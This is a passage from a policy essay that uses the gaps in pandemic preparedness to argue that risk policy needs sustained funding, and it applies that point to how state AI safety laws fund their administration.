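By this table, governments should have been well prepared for a pandemic. They feared a new respiratory virus, and unlike Berg they had plenty of evidence, because influenza pandemics in 1957 and 1968 had each killed at least a million people. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 before health officials contained it. Doctors, the World Bank and several expert commissions pressed for action. In 2016 one international commission estimated that good preparation would cost $4.5 billion a year, about 60 cents per person, while pandemics would cost an average of $60 billion a year. No major industry lobbied against stockpiling masks.

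After SARS, governments strengthened the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that requires countries to be able to detect and report outbreaks. But by the 2012 deadline, only about a fifth of countries said they had met its requirements. In 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza and got most of it. The government distributed about 85 million high-grade masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. According to The Option Space, the 2014 Ebola outbreak brought more calls for international coordination but no new binding agreement.

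The World Health Organization was less trusted than it might appear from the table. Critics accused it of overreacting to influenza in 2009 and of declaring an Ebola emergency too late in 2014. Readiness was harder to measure than the threat. In October 2019 a new international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both later had many more Covid-19 deaths per person than countries with much lower scores.

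These weaknesses don't seem large enough to explain the difference. The five conditions help a government adopt a rule or make a first payment, but pandemic preparation needs money every year, for masks that expire and laboratories that may stand idle. Thousands of hospitals and local agencies have to take part, and each can save money by leaving the work to others. Weak opposition helps little if nobody argues for the budget. A search for large asteroids, by contrast, is mostly finished once astronomers have found them, and one agency can do most of it. Even for asteroids, Congress passed the 2005 goal and then failed to pay for it.

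The comparison is also biased, since the first four cases are in the table only because governments acted. Even so, one counterexample is enough to show that the five conditions do not guarantee action.

State AI laws will need this kind of continuing effort, since someone has to read the safety plans and incident reports long after news coverage fades. New York and Illinois have partly provided for this by letting the state charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so funding will depend less on whether legislators are still worried. California's law has no such charge.
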